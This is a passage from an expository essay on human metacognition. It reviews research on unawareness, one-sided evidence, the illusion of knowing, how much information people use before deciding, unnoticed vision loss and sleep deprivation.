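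Economists usually model what people know by listing the possible states of the world and specifying which ones a person considers possible in each. Dekel and colleagues use a story about Sherlock Holmes to show what goes wrong with this approach. If a man breaks in, the dog barks, and if a dog breaks in, the cat howls. One night there is silence. Holmes concludes that nobody broke in, but Watson doesn't see what the silence means and still considers all three states possible. He doesn't know whether there was a human intruder, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know. Many economists thought a model like this could represent unawareness.

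But in this model, "Watson is unaware of the possibility of a human intruder" and "Nobody broke in" are both true only in the state where nobody broke in. The standard approach treats statements that are true in the same states as the same statement. Since Watson is aware of the possibility that nobody broke in, he must also be aware that he is unaware of the possibility of a human intruder, which is absurd.

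Dekel and colleagues proved that the problem is general. They set three conditions on unawareness:

- If someone is unaware of a possibility, they don't know that it is true, and they don't know that they don't know it.
- Nobody knows that they are unaware of a specific possibility.
- If someone is unaware of a possibility, they are also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose the homeowner is unaware of the driveway rule. The third condition implies that she is also unaware of her unawareness. The first then implies that she doesn't know that she doesn't know she is unaware of the rule. But the second implies that nobody in any state knows they are unaware of the rule, so "she doesn't know she is unaware of the rule" is true in every state. In standard models, people know whatever is true in every state, so she both knows this and doesn't know it. The only way to avoid the contradiction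 is for nobody to be unaware of anything.

In symbols, let U(E) be the set of states in which she is unaware of E, K(E) the set in which she knows E, and Ω the set of all states. The symbol ⊆ means that every state in the first set is also in the second, and ∅ is the empty set:

U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

If economists drop the assumption that people know whatever is true in every state, but still assume that people who know one thing know everything it implies, then someone who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing.

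Real people are unaware of many things and still know others, so the theorem reveals a fault in the models. Dekel and colleagues trace the fault to the models' states, which describe the world both as the economist sees it and as the person sees it. The homeowner's own picture of the world should leave out the driveway rule, so that the rule is neither true nor false in that picture.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, built a model with several sets of states, some with richer vocabularies than others, in which people reason only with the vocabulary they have. The model allows for real unawareness and satisfies the conditions earlier writers had proposed. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, prefers to keep the standard model and revise the assumption that people know whatever is true in every state, arguing that real unawareness violates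 it anyway.

Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo developed a logic that can express "there is something I'm unaware of". A person can know this without being able to name the thing. Dekel and colleagues also accept that people can know they are unaware of something. Their second condition only rules out knowing which possibility that is.

### Knowing that there are errors somewhere

Authors often admit in a preface that their book contains mistakes. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, imagines a writer who believes every statement in his new book. Readers and reviewers have found errors in his earlier books, so he also believes that at least one statement in this one is false. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, but they can't all be true. Makinson tentatively concludes that each belief is rational on its own but the set isn't, so the writer ought to change his beliefs.

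The conflict is less troubling if beliefs come in degrees. Suppose the book makes 300 independent statements and the author is 99% sure of each. The chance that all are right is 0.99^300, or about 5%. He can therefore be 95% sure that the book contains an error and 99% sure of any statement a reader picks out, without contradicting himself.

The author learned about his errors from other people's corrections. Even if he rereads the book, examines his thinking about each statement and finds no serious doubt, he will have as much reason as before to expect errors. Nora, who seldom had doubts when she lacked something important, could use a similar record of corrections. She could learn from it how often she is missing something when she feels no doubt, though not what she is missing.

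General claims about ignorance can also go wrong. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that nobody can identify a specific question that science will never answer, because nobody can foresee the concepts that future scientists will use. History gives this some support, since Auguste Comte declared that people could never learn what the stars are made of, and scientists later found out. But Rescher then said that science will never settle whether any questions are unanswerable. As Raleigh points out, this seems to be a specific question of the kind that Rescher said nobody could identify.

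These proofs don't explain why people report that they know enough. When the passenger asks "Do you know enough to honk?", the driver doesn't have to name the missing fact. "There may be something I haven't seen" would have been a true answer, and the driver could have known it was true without contradiction. Fitch and Fine therefore give little support to the view that missing information leaves nothing to notice. They show that a person can't identify a fact as one they don't know, but the view also has to explain why the person doesn't suspect that such facts exist.

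However, an admission that applies to every decision doesn't help anyone choose between them. Someone who always says "I'm probably missing something" is like Ruth, who was equally confident in all her answers. The driver needed a more specific admission, such as "I can't see the road in front of that car". The driver could have known this without knowing what was on the road, and so could have looked before honking.

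## Whether people notice that information is missing

The driver behind the stationary car could have known that they might not have seen everything. To test whether people do suspect this, researchers withhold information from some people, give others all of it, and ask both groups how well informed and how sure they feel. Of the three views, only the monitoring view requires people with less information to feel less sure.

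### Half the arguments about a school

Gehlbach and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind online with 1,261 people in the United States. Everyone read an article about a school in a region where the underground water was drying up. The school could stay separate and hope for rain, or merge with another school, which had its own risks. A control group of 252 people read seven points: three for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral. Another 503 people read only the neutral point and the arguments for merging, and 506 read only the neutral point and the arguments for staying separate. Neither of these two groups could have known that there were other arguments.

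Everyone then said what the school board should do and how confident they were that their recommendation was the smartest choice. The control group and half of the others also rated their information and their competence to decide.

| | All seven points | Four points, for merging | Four points, for staying separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended merging | 55% | about 88% | about 23% |
| Felt competence to decide, from 0 to 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
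| Share of other people expected to agree | 62% | 68% | 65% |

The choice of arguments shifted the recommendations by about 65 percentage points but did not change how well informed people felt. On a scale from 0 to 1, people given four points rated the adequacy of their information the same, on average, as people given seven, with a margin of error of about 0.02. People given four points were also more confident in their recommendation, at 0.71 against 0.65. The researchers had expected confidence to be about equal and treat this result as exploratory.

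The people who hadn't rated their information read a second article with the three arguments they had missed. Their confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.67. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that first opinions would stick even then, but about a third of these readers changed their recommendation. In the end 52% favoured merging, close to the control group's 55%. The missing arguments therefore mattered, although people hadn't felt less well informed without them. The researchers suspect that readers changed their minds easily because the school was invented and they had no earlier opinions about it, as they would about capital punishment.

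The equal ratings of adequacy are weaker evidence than they look, though. The scale averaged answers to five questions about whether the information was sufficient in quantity, relevant, believable, important and trustworthy. A reader could reasonably find four arguments as believable as seven. If people with four points had rated the quantity 0.1 lower and everything else the same, the average would have dropped by only 0.02, which is about the margin of error. But the researchers also asked more directly whether people understood enough of the key details to make a good decision, and the average answer in every group was about two-thirds of the way up the scale.

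Each person also rated only one article, with nothing to compare it to. They didn't claim to know everything. Their curiosity to read a second article averaged 70 out of 100, and they answered near the middle of the scale when asked whether they still had questions about the school. "Enough" may have meant only enough to give an opinion about a fictional school. Still, people who had read only four of the seven points gave much the same answers about remaining questions as people who had read all seven.

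The published experiment repeated the team's first study, which had given similar results. Earlier work by other researchers also supports the finding that people are surer with less information.

### When people know they have heard one side

People in the school experiment could hardly have allowed for arguments they didn't know about. *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) describes an experiment in which some students knew they were missing arguments. The students read short summaries of six legal disputes. In one, a store manager had a union representative handcuffed for talking to employees on the shop floor, and the representative sued for false arrest. Some students read the background and one side's arguments, and others read the background and both sides' arguments. Every student estimated how many of 20 other students, who had read both sides,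 had ruled for the plaintiff. They also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the right number.

The researchers repeatedly told students who had read only one side's arguments that the 20 "jurors" had read both. The arguments added no facts to the background, so a careful reader could have guessed most of what was missing. For example, the background mentioned that the union contract allowed the manager to send the representative to a back room, and the store argued the same thing. In a later experiment, actors playing lawyers delivered longer arguments on video.

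| Average estimate of votes for the plaintiff, out of 20 | Plaintiff's side only | Both sides | Defendant's side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases | 12.3 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Filmed cases | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.7 |

Students leaned towards the side they had heard, although they knew that the jurors had heard both. They were also slightly surer of their estimates than students who had heard both sides, even though their estimates were generally less accurate. Their ranges were about 10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1, for the written cases, and 7.9, compared with 8.6, for the filmed ones. The lean, and so the error, was greatest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, which made the missing side matter most.

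In a final experiment, half of the students first said whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. Among these students, the estimates of those who had read opposite sides differed by 2.7 votes, compared with 7.1 among students who weren't asked. On average, students expected the other side to be only slightly weaker, so they apparently hadn't thought about the missing arguments until they were asked, rather than having dismissed them.

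When the researchers asked participants whether hearing both sides would make them more or less confident, 60% said more and 25% said less. Yet in the earlier experiments, students who heard both sides were less confident than those who heard only one. People believe that more evidence should make them surer, but their confidence seems to depend more on whether the evidence is consistent than on how much of it they have.

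People don't ignore the missing side altogether. In four experiments by Craig McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), people heard both sides of a dispute, one after the other. A weak case for one side often made them more confident in the other side, even though the weak case, taken alone, gave its own side some support. This makes sense if listeners have a rough idea of how strong a case should be and notice when it falls short, which they can do only after hearing it.

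### Causes missing from a list

A reminder that something is missing may also be too general to help. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied the branching diagrams that engineers use to show how a system could fail. Their diagram of why a car might not start had main branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Some saw a version without three of the main branches.

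When the diagram left out three branches, cars with those faults belonged under "all other problems". Suppose mechanics with the full diagram put 40 cars under those three branches and 5 under "all other problems". Mechanics with the shorter diagram should then have put about 45 under "all other problems". Fischhoff and colleagues found that people were "quite insensitive" to the omissions and put too few of the extra cases there. People also gave a cause more weight when the researchers split its branch in two.

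Mechanics know that ignitions fail, so they already had the missing information in memory. The diagram even included a category for omitted causes, but its label, "all other problems", didn't mention ignitions, and to fill it properly mechanics had to think of each cause without help. "Do you know enough to honk?" is just as vague. The question that helped Brenner's students specified what was missing, the other side's arguments, so they only had to consider how strong those might be.

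### Contradictions on the page

Young children have a similar difficulty when they have only part of the information. Three-year-olds who never saw the object in a box can say they don't know what it is. But when children see several toys and one is then put in the box out of sight, most of those under about five say they know which one it is. Seeing the toys seems to be enough to make them feel informed.

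Schoolchildren often miss gaps and contradictions in what they are told. In 1977 the psychologist Ellen Markman gave young schoolchildren game instructions that left out something essential, and the youngest often didn't realise this until they tried to play. In *Realizing That You Don't Understand* (1979), she tested children with essays that contradicted themselves. Even 12-year-olds accepted many essays with seemingly obvious contradictions as making sense, although they could recall the sentences, could draw the necessary inferences and were generally willing to question the experimenter. Markman concluded that a child has to hold both statements in mind and compare them to notice a contradiction, and that children this age can do this but don't do it spontaneously.

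Adults don't always notice problems in a text either, even when asked to look for them. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, told 94 students to look for contradictions that might appear in the texts they were about to read. Each student read three texts, two of which ended with a pair of contradictory sentences. The students could reread as much as they liked, and then rated how well they had understood each text from 1 to 4. The researchers counted an "illusion of knowing" when a student missed the contradiction and gave a rating of 3 or 4.

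In one experiment, researchers varied the length of texts and the wording of the last sentence. One text described frequent swings in voters' opinions. In one version, the last sentence was an explanation for "this stability in the opinions of the electorate", as if the reader had already read about stability. A reader who looks back for it finds the frequent swings instead. In the other version, the last sentence was an argument that voters were confused, ending with "thus stabilizing political opinions". Here the stability is a new conclusion, so the reader has no reason to look back.

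| Text | Missed the contradiction | Missed it and claimed good understanding |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph, worded as already mentioned | 11% | 6% |
| One paragraph, worded as new | 32% | 15% |
| Three paragraphs, worded as already mentioned | 36% | 23% |
| Three paragraphs, worded as new | 62% | 51% |

Glenberg and colleagues explain the high ratings by what they call a default assumption. Readers assume they understand, without continually checking, until they hit a problem such as an unfamiliar technical term or a reference to something the text hasn't mentioned. This takes almost no effort and usually works. It works worst in unfamiliar subjects, where readers are least able to tell that two statements conflict. On this account, people do have error signals, as the monitoring view holds, but they treat the lack of a signal as a sign that they understand.

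The results weakly suggest that the readers were monitoring more than this. Students who missed a contradiction claimed good understanding 68% of the time, compared with 80% for students who found one. But the difference is too small to be sure of, and difficulty could also explain it, since readers who found a text hard would have been more likely both to miss the contradiction and to rate their understanding low.

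Later researchers have found such illusions with other materials. Avhustiuk, Pasichnyk and Kalamazh (2018), in *The Illusion of Knowing in Metacognitive Monitoring*, had 262 Ukrainian students learn texts, statements and pairs of words. The students overrated themselves more clearly when predicting their performance than when judging their answers afterwards. The effect of text length is less settled. Avhustiuk and colleagues cite work in which shorter texts produced more of the illusion, but Glenberg and colleagues thought that introductory paragraphs might help readers who expected an essay exam.

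### What more information does

Although people with less information can be surer, giving people more information often makes them less cautious. In *Overconfidence in case-study judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, including eight clinical psychologists, the life story of a young man in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes and said how likely each answer was to be right. Each question had five options, so guessing would get 20% right.

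| Stage | What the judges had read | Right answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few basic facts | 26% | 33% |
| 2 | His childhood as well | 23% | 39% |
| 3 | His years at school and college as well | 28% | 46% |
| 4 | His army service and later life as well | 28% | 53% |

By the end, the judges knew far more about the man but were hardly better at answering the questions. Their overconfidence grew from 7 points to 25. They also changed fewer answers at each stage, so they seem to have interpreted new details to fit the view of him they had already formed. Oskamp used only one case, though, and the judges might have done better with questions that the life story helped to answer.

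More information therefore made Oskamp's judges surer and Gehlbach's readers less sure. One explanation, from Brenner and colleagues, is that Oskamp's instalments mostly agreed with each other, while the two sides of a dispute conflict. They cite other experiments in which people predicted how many games baseball teams would win in a season. People generally gave wider ranges when they learned something that conflicted with what they already knew about a team, such as that it had good pitchers but poor hitters. Koriat's models left open whether someone who hasn't heard the objections to a plan would be more or less sure than someone who has, but in these experiments confidence depended more on whether the reasons agreed than on how many there were.

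In *Information Illusion*, Oehler, Horn and Wendt (2025) had 196 business students predict the prices of three stocks three months ahead, with small cash prizes for the best forecasts. The students also rated from 0 to 10 whether they had received all the relevant information. For one stock, they saw a price chart and past returns. For another, they also saw figures from the company's accounts, and for the third, they saw all this plus details such as the number of employees and headquarters location. They felt better informed about the stocks with more information, but their forecasts were no different and no more accurate.

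Unlike the readers of the school article, these students did respond to the amount of information, most likely because each student saw all three amounts and could compare them. They noticed a difference in quantity, but the extra material didn't help them. Since stock prices are very hard to predict over three months, the experiment can't show how people would judge useful information. It does show that someone can feel better informed without doing the task any better. The student revising for her exam could make the same mistake if she judged her preparation by the thickness of her notes.

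### Stopping sooner than expected

People may also expect to want more information than they end up using. Klein and O'Brien (2018) tested this in seven studies with more than 2,000 people, reported in *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*. In most of the studies, one group examined something piece by piece and stopped when they had made up their minds. Another group predicted how many pieces they would need, usually after trying one.

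| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings seen before deciding whether they liked the style | 16.3 | 3.5 |
| Small cups of a vegetable juice before deciding whether they liked it | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Bad results or actions in a row before judging someone negatively | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Days of an email service before deciding whether they liked it | 3.4 | 3.0 |

Boredom doesn't explain the gap, because people looking at the paintings, for instance, had to view all 40 no matter when they decided. The gap also appeared when people judged how much information someone else would need. Business students wrote an average of 3.8 short essays, as many as they thought a hiring manager would need to form an impression of them, but the managers stopped reading after an average of 2.1.

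Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated one finding from each of 26 papers. Only 14 of the findings replicated, and FORRT, which keeps a catalogue of replications, lists Klein and O'Brien's among them. Across all 26, effects averaged 45% of their original size, so the true gap may well be smaller than the one Klein and O'Brien measured.

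Nelson and Narens described a student who sets a standard and studies until she reaches it. Klein and O'Brien's results suggest that people set a higher standard when they imagine a task than they use when they do it. Klein and O'Brien attribute this to people reacting to each piece of evidence as it arrives, without foreseeing how soon those reactions will add up to a judgment. A manager who says she wants five reports before judging an employee may feel after three that she has seen enough, and that feeling includes no reminder of the other two.

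People can also underestimate how much information they will seek. In *Metacognition of curiosity*, people predicted how often they would turn over cards to see information that was of no use to them, then did so more often than they had predicted. People may therefore be poor at predicting their appetite for information in general, not just prone to overestimating it.

### When it is reasonable to stop

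Stopping early is sometimes reasonable. Klein and O'Brien's participants were mostly deciding what they liked, and someone who dislikes a juice after one cup is probably right. Economists use the term rational inattention for choosing to do without information that isn't worth what it takes to get. UCLA Anderson Review's *How People Gather Information — or Don't — to Make Decisions* gives the example of a shopper who reads some reviews, visits a couple of stores and buys a refrigerator that looks good enough.

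Roughly, it is worth looking further if

chance of changing the decision × gain from the change > cost of looking

Suppose another hour of reading reviews would give the shopper a 5% chance of finding a refrigerator worth $100 more to her. The expected gain is $5, so she can reasonably stop. The driver had more reason to check, because leaning forward to look would have taken only a second, even though there was only a small chance that someone was crossing.

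On some tasks, more information does not make people more accurate. In another of Klein and O'Brien's studies, people guessed the winners of 20 US Senate races from photographs of the candidates. They got about 15 right whether they saw each pair for one second or for five. When other participants could pay for longer looks out of their winnings, 60% did, but they gained nothing by it. The researchers had picked races in which the more competent-looking candidate tended to win, so a glance was unusually informative. *How context influences the processing of relevant information and judgment accuracy* reports a similar result for 81 people diagnosing misconceptions. They used an average of 5.6 pieces of information when access was unrestricted and 1.3 when it was restricted, but were equally accurate.

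The school merger was a different kind of task, because the three extra arguments changed about a third of the recommendations. Ed O'Brien told Chicago Booth that people find it hard to know in advance which kind they are facing. To apply the rule, they have to estimate how likely more information is to change their minds, and the evidence they already have affects that estimate. Someone who has heard three arguments for merging and none against will probably think a change of mind is unlikely.

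### A missing signal or an unasked question

People might fail to notice missing information because nothing signals that it is missing, or because they never ask themselves a question that would reveal it. Gehlbach and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They write that people rarely stop to consider what they may be missing, and suggest that wondering "do I have enough information?" might make people humbler. But their own participants answered nearly the same question, and those with four points felt as well informed as those with seven. When people have no hint of the missing facts, asking themselves a general question doesn't seem to reveal the gap, as Kahneman's "what you see is all there is" would predict.

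Failing to ask what is missing better explains the errors of people who could have worked it out. Brenner's students could imagine the other side's case and the mechanics knew about ignitions, but they gave this knowledge too little weight. Asking can help in such cases if the question directs attention to the right place. Even that doesn't always work, since Glenberg's students missed many contradictions although they were looking for them.

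None of these experiments supports the monitoring view's prediction that people will feel less sure when they lack outside information. People who had heard only one side were more confident, which is also a problem for the simplest version of the view that a gap leaves nothing to notice, because that version predicts equal confidence. The cue view explains this result best. Without the opposing arguments, people had one less source of doubt, and they had no separate signal of why they felt so sure.

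People can sometimes learn from another source, rather than by introspection, that they are missing information. *Knowing Unknowns in an Age of Information Overload* (2025) describes a measure of how much of the available range of information a person sees when searching the web. Making people aware of this while they browsed reduced their resistance to factual information.

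## Whether a failing faculty reports its own failure

The people who read half the arguments about a school had nothing wrong with their minds. Monitoring has a better chance of detecting a fault when someone's sight or attention fails, unless it depends on the failing faculty, in which case both would fail together. Some psychologists claim that skills involve this kind of dependence, because people need a skill in order to judge how much of it they have. The monitoring view requires that at least some people who lose an ability know they have lost it.

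### Losing sight without knowing it

Seneca wrote about a woman called Harpaste who suddenly went blind and didn't know it. She kept asking her attendant to move her to other rooms, saying hers were too dark. Neurologists now call this Anton syndrome. It is rare, and usually follows a stroke that damages the visual areas on both sides of the brain. Michel, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *When visual metacognition fails*, describe a man who mistook a comb for a small exercise book. When his questioner suggested that the book might be a memory, he replied that he did see it. Another patient couldn't say how many fingers his doctor was holding up, but insisted loudly that he could see well.

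Many more people lose only part of their sight, and they often don't notice either.

| Condition | Share of patients who are unaware |
|---|---|
| Blindness in half of the visual field after brain damage | 19% to 88%, across six studies |
| Blind patches from macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina | 56% of 153 people in one study, and 84% to 98% in others |
| Open-angle glaucoma, which slowly damages the optic nerve | About half don't know they have the disease |

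Estimates of how many patients are unaware of their half-field blindness vary widely, and Michel and colleagues suspect that timing explains part of the variation. The study that found 19% tested patients within a week of their stroke, while one that found 62% tested them within a day. Many patients may therefore realize within the first few days what has happened. This is only a plausible guess, because the studies may also differ in other ways.

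The glaucoma figure is weaker evidence of failed monitoring than the other two. Early glaucoma may take little sight, so some of those patients may have had no loss to notice. The people with macular degeneration had dense blind patches where neither eye could make up for the other. Some patches were as wide as 30 degrees, which Michel and colleagues compare to a hand held at arm's length.

Clinicians often diagnose unawareness of half-field blindness when a patient doesn't report the loss even when asked directly. So these patients are more like people who answer a question wrongly than people who never considered it. They don't seem to be protecting themselves from bad news, because most accept the loss once an eye test shows it. But a few remain unaware for months despite such tests.

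### How people find out that their sight has changed

Michel and colleagues argue that people have to discover a loss of sight in several steps:

1. The brain forms an expectation of what normal sight would provide.
2. It compares this expectation with the signals coming from the eyes.
3. If the two don't match, it produces an error signal.
4. The error signal changes what the person believes about their own sight.

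Without an error signal, people keep believing they see normally. Mazor, one of the paper's authors, describes how people judge that something is absent by similarly relying on what they would have noticed if it were there. This process can fail in three places.

| What fails | How it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The input | The brain supplies images of its own, and the person mistakes them for sight | The man who saw an exercise book |
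| The expectation | The damage also destroys the ability to form it, or a slow disease gives it time to adapt | Sudden loss of colour vision, or macular degeneration |
| The change of belief | The systems that monitor the mind are themselves damaged | Rare cases of Anton syndrome with damage to the front of the brain |

Imagery can't be the whole explanation even in the first kind of case. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have lost sight and have vivid visual hallucinations, yet they know their sight is impaired. To be unaware of the loss, a person would also have to be unable to tell their own images from what comes in through the eyes.

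A man who had lost his colour vision illustrates the second kind. He said all the coloured objects in front of him were greyish. When his examiners pointed out the problem, he was astonished and blamed the lighting. He still knew the facts about colour, since he remarked that everyone knows spinach is green. Michel and colleagues suggest that people who are asked about their sight try to imagine how things used to look, which requires the damaged brain areas. What such a patient imagines would then match what he sees, so he would find nothing wrong.

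There is less evidence for the third kind. The patients with frontal damage are few and often have other mental difficulties. In one study, patients who were unaware of their half-field blindness were more overconfident when solving riddles than patients who knew about theirs. Poor monitoring may have made them more likely to overlook the blindness, but the study can't show whether they monitored themselves poorly before the stroke.

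The monitor fails because the faculty has failed in only one of these cases, where the damage that takes away sight also takes away the expectation of it. In the others, the monitor receives misleading images, adapts to a slow change, or breaks down separately. A patient's unawareness alone therefore does not show that people monitor a faculty by using that same faculty.

The model, surprisingly, predicts that people should notice a partial loss more readily than a total one. Someone who can still see a little can form an expectation of what they should see, and notice that the rest of the view falls short of it. In line with this, several patients became aware of their loss only when their sight began to return. The man who couldn't see colours realised it as they came back over two months.

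These cases fit the prediction, but recovering patients have also had more time to bump into things and hear from doctors. Macular degeneration and glaucoma also leave people with some sight, many of whom don't notice the loss. The model's explanation is that these diseases progress slowly, so it is compatible with people either noticing a partial loss or missing it. A fairer test would compare sudden partial losses with sudden total ones, the same number of days after onset.

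Some patients act on a loss they don't report. People with half-field blindness may turn their heads more often towards the blind side while saying that their sight is normal. In the terms used for the typist's mistakes, they have a signal they can use but can't report. Turning the head also brings more of the scene into view, so there is less of a mismatch to notice. But a patient who catches himself doing it may start to wonder why.

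Many patients learn of the loss only by failing a test they expected to pass. Michel and colleagues conclude that these patients learn about their sight from what they can and can't do, not through introspection. This makes it harder to score the three views. In the studies of half-field blindness, between 12% and 81% of patients knew about it, as the monitoring view requires. But they may have known because they had walked into a door frame, which an onlooker could also have seen.

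### Two weeks of short nights

Healthy people may be better at noticing their own impairments than people with brain damage. Researchers can test this by depriving healthy people of sleep, which impairs their attention without injuring them. In the best-known experiment, published by Hans Van Dongen, David Dinges and colleagues in 2003, 48 healthy adults lived in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 35 of them to 8, 6 or 4 hours in bed for 14 nights, and kept the other 13 awake for 88 hours, including three nights.

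Every two hours, the volunteers spent ten minutes pressing a button as soon as a signal appeared. The researchers counted any response slower than half a second as a lapse. They also asked the volunteers to rate their sleepiness. They concluded that people on short sleep were largely unaware of how far their performance had declined.

After two weeks, the 6-hour group had about as many lapses as people have after one sleepless night. Only the 4-hour group had as many as people have after two, and the 8-hour group showed no reliable change. Popular accounts often say that two weeks of six-hour nights are as bad as two nights without sleep, but Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, a scheduling company's summary of the results, explains that this confuses the 6-hour group with the 4-hour group.

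Sleepiness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose by about 1 point in both the 6-hour and 4-hour groups. They rose fairly steadily, by more than 2 points, in people who stayed awake throughout. That steady rise allows a rough check on whether the short sleepers felt less sleepy than their lapses warranted. If ratings rise by 2 points over three sleepless nights, they should rise by about 0.7 after one and 1.3 after two.

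| Time in bed for 14 nights | Lapses at the end were like those after | Rise in sleepiness that would match | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | One sleepless night | About 0.7 points | About 1 point |
| 4 hours | Two sleepless nights | About 1.3 points | About 1 point |

By this measure, people on six hours of sleep felt at least as sleepy as others with the same number of lapses, and only those on four hours felt less sleepy. Each group had only 13 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference between the groups' ratings.

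The change in sleepiness ratings over time is stronger evidence of unawareness. The ratings rose after the first short nights and then levelled off, while lapses kept increasing almost in a straight line. Someone in the second week would have lapsed more often than in the first but felt hardly any sleepier.

An earlier experiment from Dinges's group gave a different result. In *Cumulative sleepiness, mood disturbance, and psychomotor vigilance performance decrements* (1997), 16 people slept for about five hours a night for a week. Their sleepiness and lapses both rose mostly over the first two and the last two days, but sleepiness tended to rise about a day earlier, which gave them early warning of their own decline.

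The two results may differ less than they seem to. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* describes the same pattern in both experiments: a clear rise in sleepiness after the first short night, then a modest one. The earlier experiment's main results also cover only seven nights, while the later one's cover fourteen, although some volunteers in the earlier experiment were still sleepier and performing worse after the seventh day.

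Performance doesn't always keep getting worse when people sleep too little. Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues, in *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), gave 66 volunteers 3, 5, 7 or 9 hours in bed a night for a week. People in the 5-hour and 7-hour groups slowed down at first and then seemed to level off at a lower speed, while those in the 3-hour group kept getting worse. If someone's performance has levelled off, a sleepiness rating that also levels off isn't evidence that they are monitoring themselves poorly.

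### Whether feeling alert is a report about ability

The volunteers in these experiments rated how sleepy they were, not how well they were performing. Belenky's and Van Dongen's volunteers both used the Stanford Sleepiness Scale, which runs from feeling active and wide awake to losing the struggle to stay awake. A person could rate their sleepiness accurately and still be wrong about their reaction times.

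The ratings may even have been accurate. Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges's *Sleep debt* (2003) treats some brain waves, recorded from 18 people in the same experiment, as objective signs of sleepiness. These signs didn't increase more with shorter nights, although lapses did. With only six people in each group, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that attention can worsen without a matching increase in sleepiness. People who said they were no sleepier than last week might have been right, and mistaken only if they concluded that they were no worse at the task.

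Tired drivers usually treat how sleepy they feel as a guide to whether it is safe to drive. *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness* (Bermudez, Klerman and colleagues, 2016) tested how well self-reported alertness predicts performance. Seventeen people lived for about three weeks on "days" of nearly 43 hours. Eight could sleep a normal amount overall, and nine got the equivalent of 5.6 hours in bed per 24 hours. The researchers compared 5,026 reaction tests with how alert people had said they felt at about the same time.

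At least one lapse occurred in 92% of tests when alertness ratings were in the lowest fifth, and in 56% when they were in the highest fifth. A low rating was therefore a good reason for caution, but a high rating did not justify much confidence. The same was true of Nora's doubts about her decisions.

People who felt equally alert also differed in how fast they responded. When they felt most alert, the well-rested people took an average of 304 milliseconds to respond and the short sleepers took 447. Felt alertness predicted reaction times better than any other single fact about a person, but less well than three outside facts combined: how long they had been awake, how much sleep they had lost in total and what time it was by their body clock. Using all four gave the best predictions. A nurse at the end of a run of night shifts might judge her own abilities better by counting her hours of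 sleep as well as asking herself how she feels.

For *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements* (2025), Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues kept 91 people awake for a night and let another 91 sleep. The next day everyone took five short tests, three times each, and rated from 1 to 9 how well they had done on each.

People who hadn't slept rated themselves lower. About 51% of their ratings were at or above the overall median, compared with 68% for people who had slept. They also did slightly worse on most of the tests, so the lower ratings were justified for the group as a whole. But individuals could hardly tell whether they had done better or worse than the typical participant. Their ratings put them on the correct side of the median 55% of the time without sleep and 59% with it, compared with about 50% for guessing.

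So a sleepless night did little harm to this kind of self-knowledge, perhaps because people had so little of it to begin with. The measure also put them at a disadvantage, since it depended on how they compared with others and nobody had asked them to make that comparison. They may have marked themselves down only because they believed that everyone does badly after a sleepless night. That belief would make the group's average rating more accurate even if nobody noticed a single mistake.

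Results differ on whether tired people notice that they are doing worse. In *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity*, people who had slept too little reported trying harder and doing worse, and they had in fact done worse. In *Effects of circadian misalignment on cognition in chronic shift workers*, the workers' ratings of their own performance stayed the same when their body clocks were out of step with their schedule, and had no clear relation to their test results. Asking these workers how sleepy they were was more informative, because their answers closely followed their lapses of attention, although the statistics imply a very small group.

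Practice can make it hard for people to notice their own decline. Van Dongen's volunteers also did sums throughout the two weeks. Van Dongen and Dinges (2005), in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*, report that the 8-hour group got steadily better at them, while the 4-hour group hardly improved. Scores in the 4-hour group never fell, so its members could have kept an accurate record of their own results and seen no harm. To see it, they would have needed to know how much they would have improved with more sleep, which only the comparison with the 8-hour group showed.

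### A delay that people don't feel

Monitoring can also fail for a fraction of a second in a rested, healthy person. Suppose someone has to press one key for a sound and another for a letter on a screen. If the letter appears just after the sound, they respond to the letter more slowly than usual, because they can't choose the second response until they have chosen the first. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

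Corallo, Sackur and colleagues (2008), in *Limits on introspection*, asked people after each trial to estimate how long they had taken. The estimates followed the real times closely when people did one task, but when they did two in quick succession, the estimates completely left out the delay the first task caused in the second. Someone who normally took half a second to respond to a letter, but eight-tenths when it came straight after a sound, would have reported about the same time for both.

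In *Mapping introspection's blind spot* (Marti et al., 2010), people gave four estimates after every trial of when they had perceived each signal, made each decision and responded. They were good at estimating how long their decisions had taken, but they didn't notice that dealing with the first signal had delayed their processing of the second. The researchers propose that people become conscious of the second signal late because the first task is using the resources they need to perceive it.

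If this is right, the monitor and the faculty fail together because both depend on the same limited resource. It would also explain how the same people could accurately judge how long one task took but miss the delay caused by doing two. Their ability to judge time was sound, but they started timing the second task too late.

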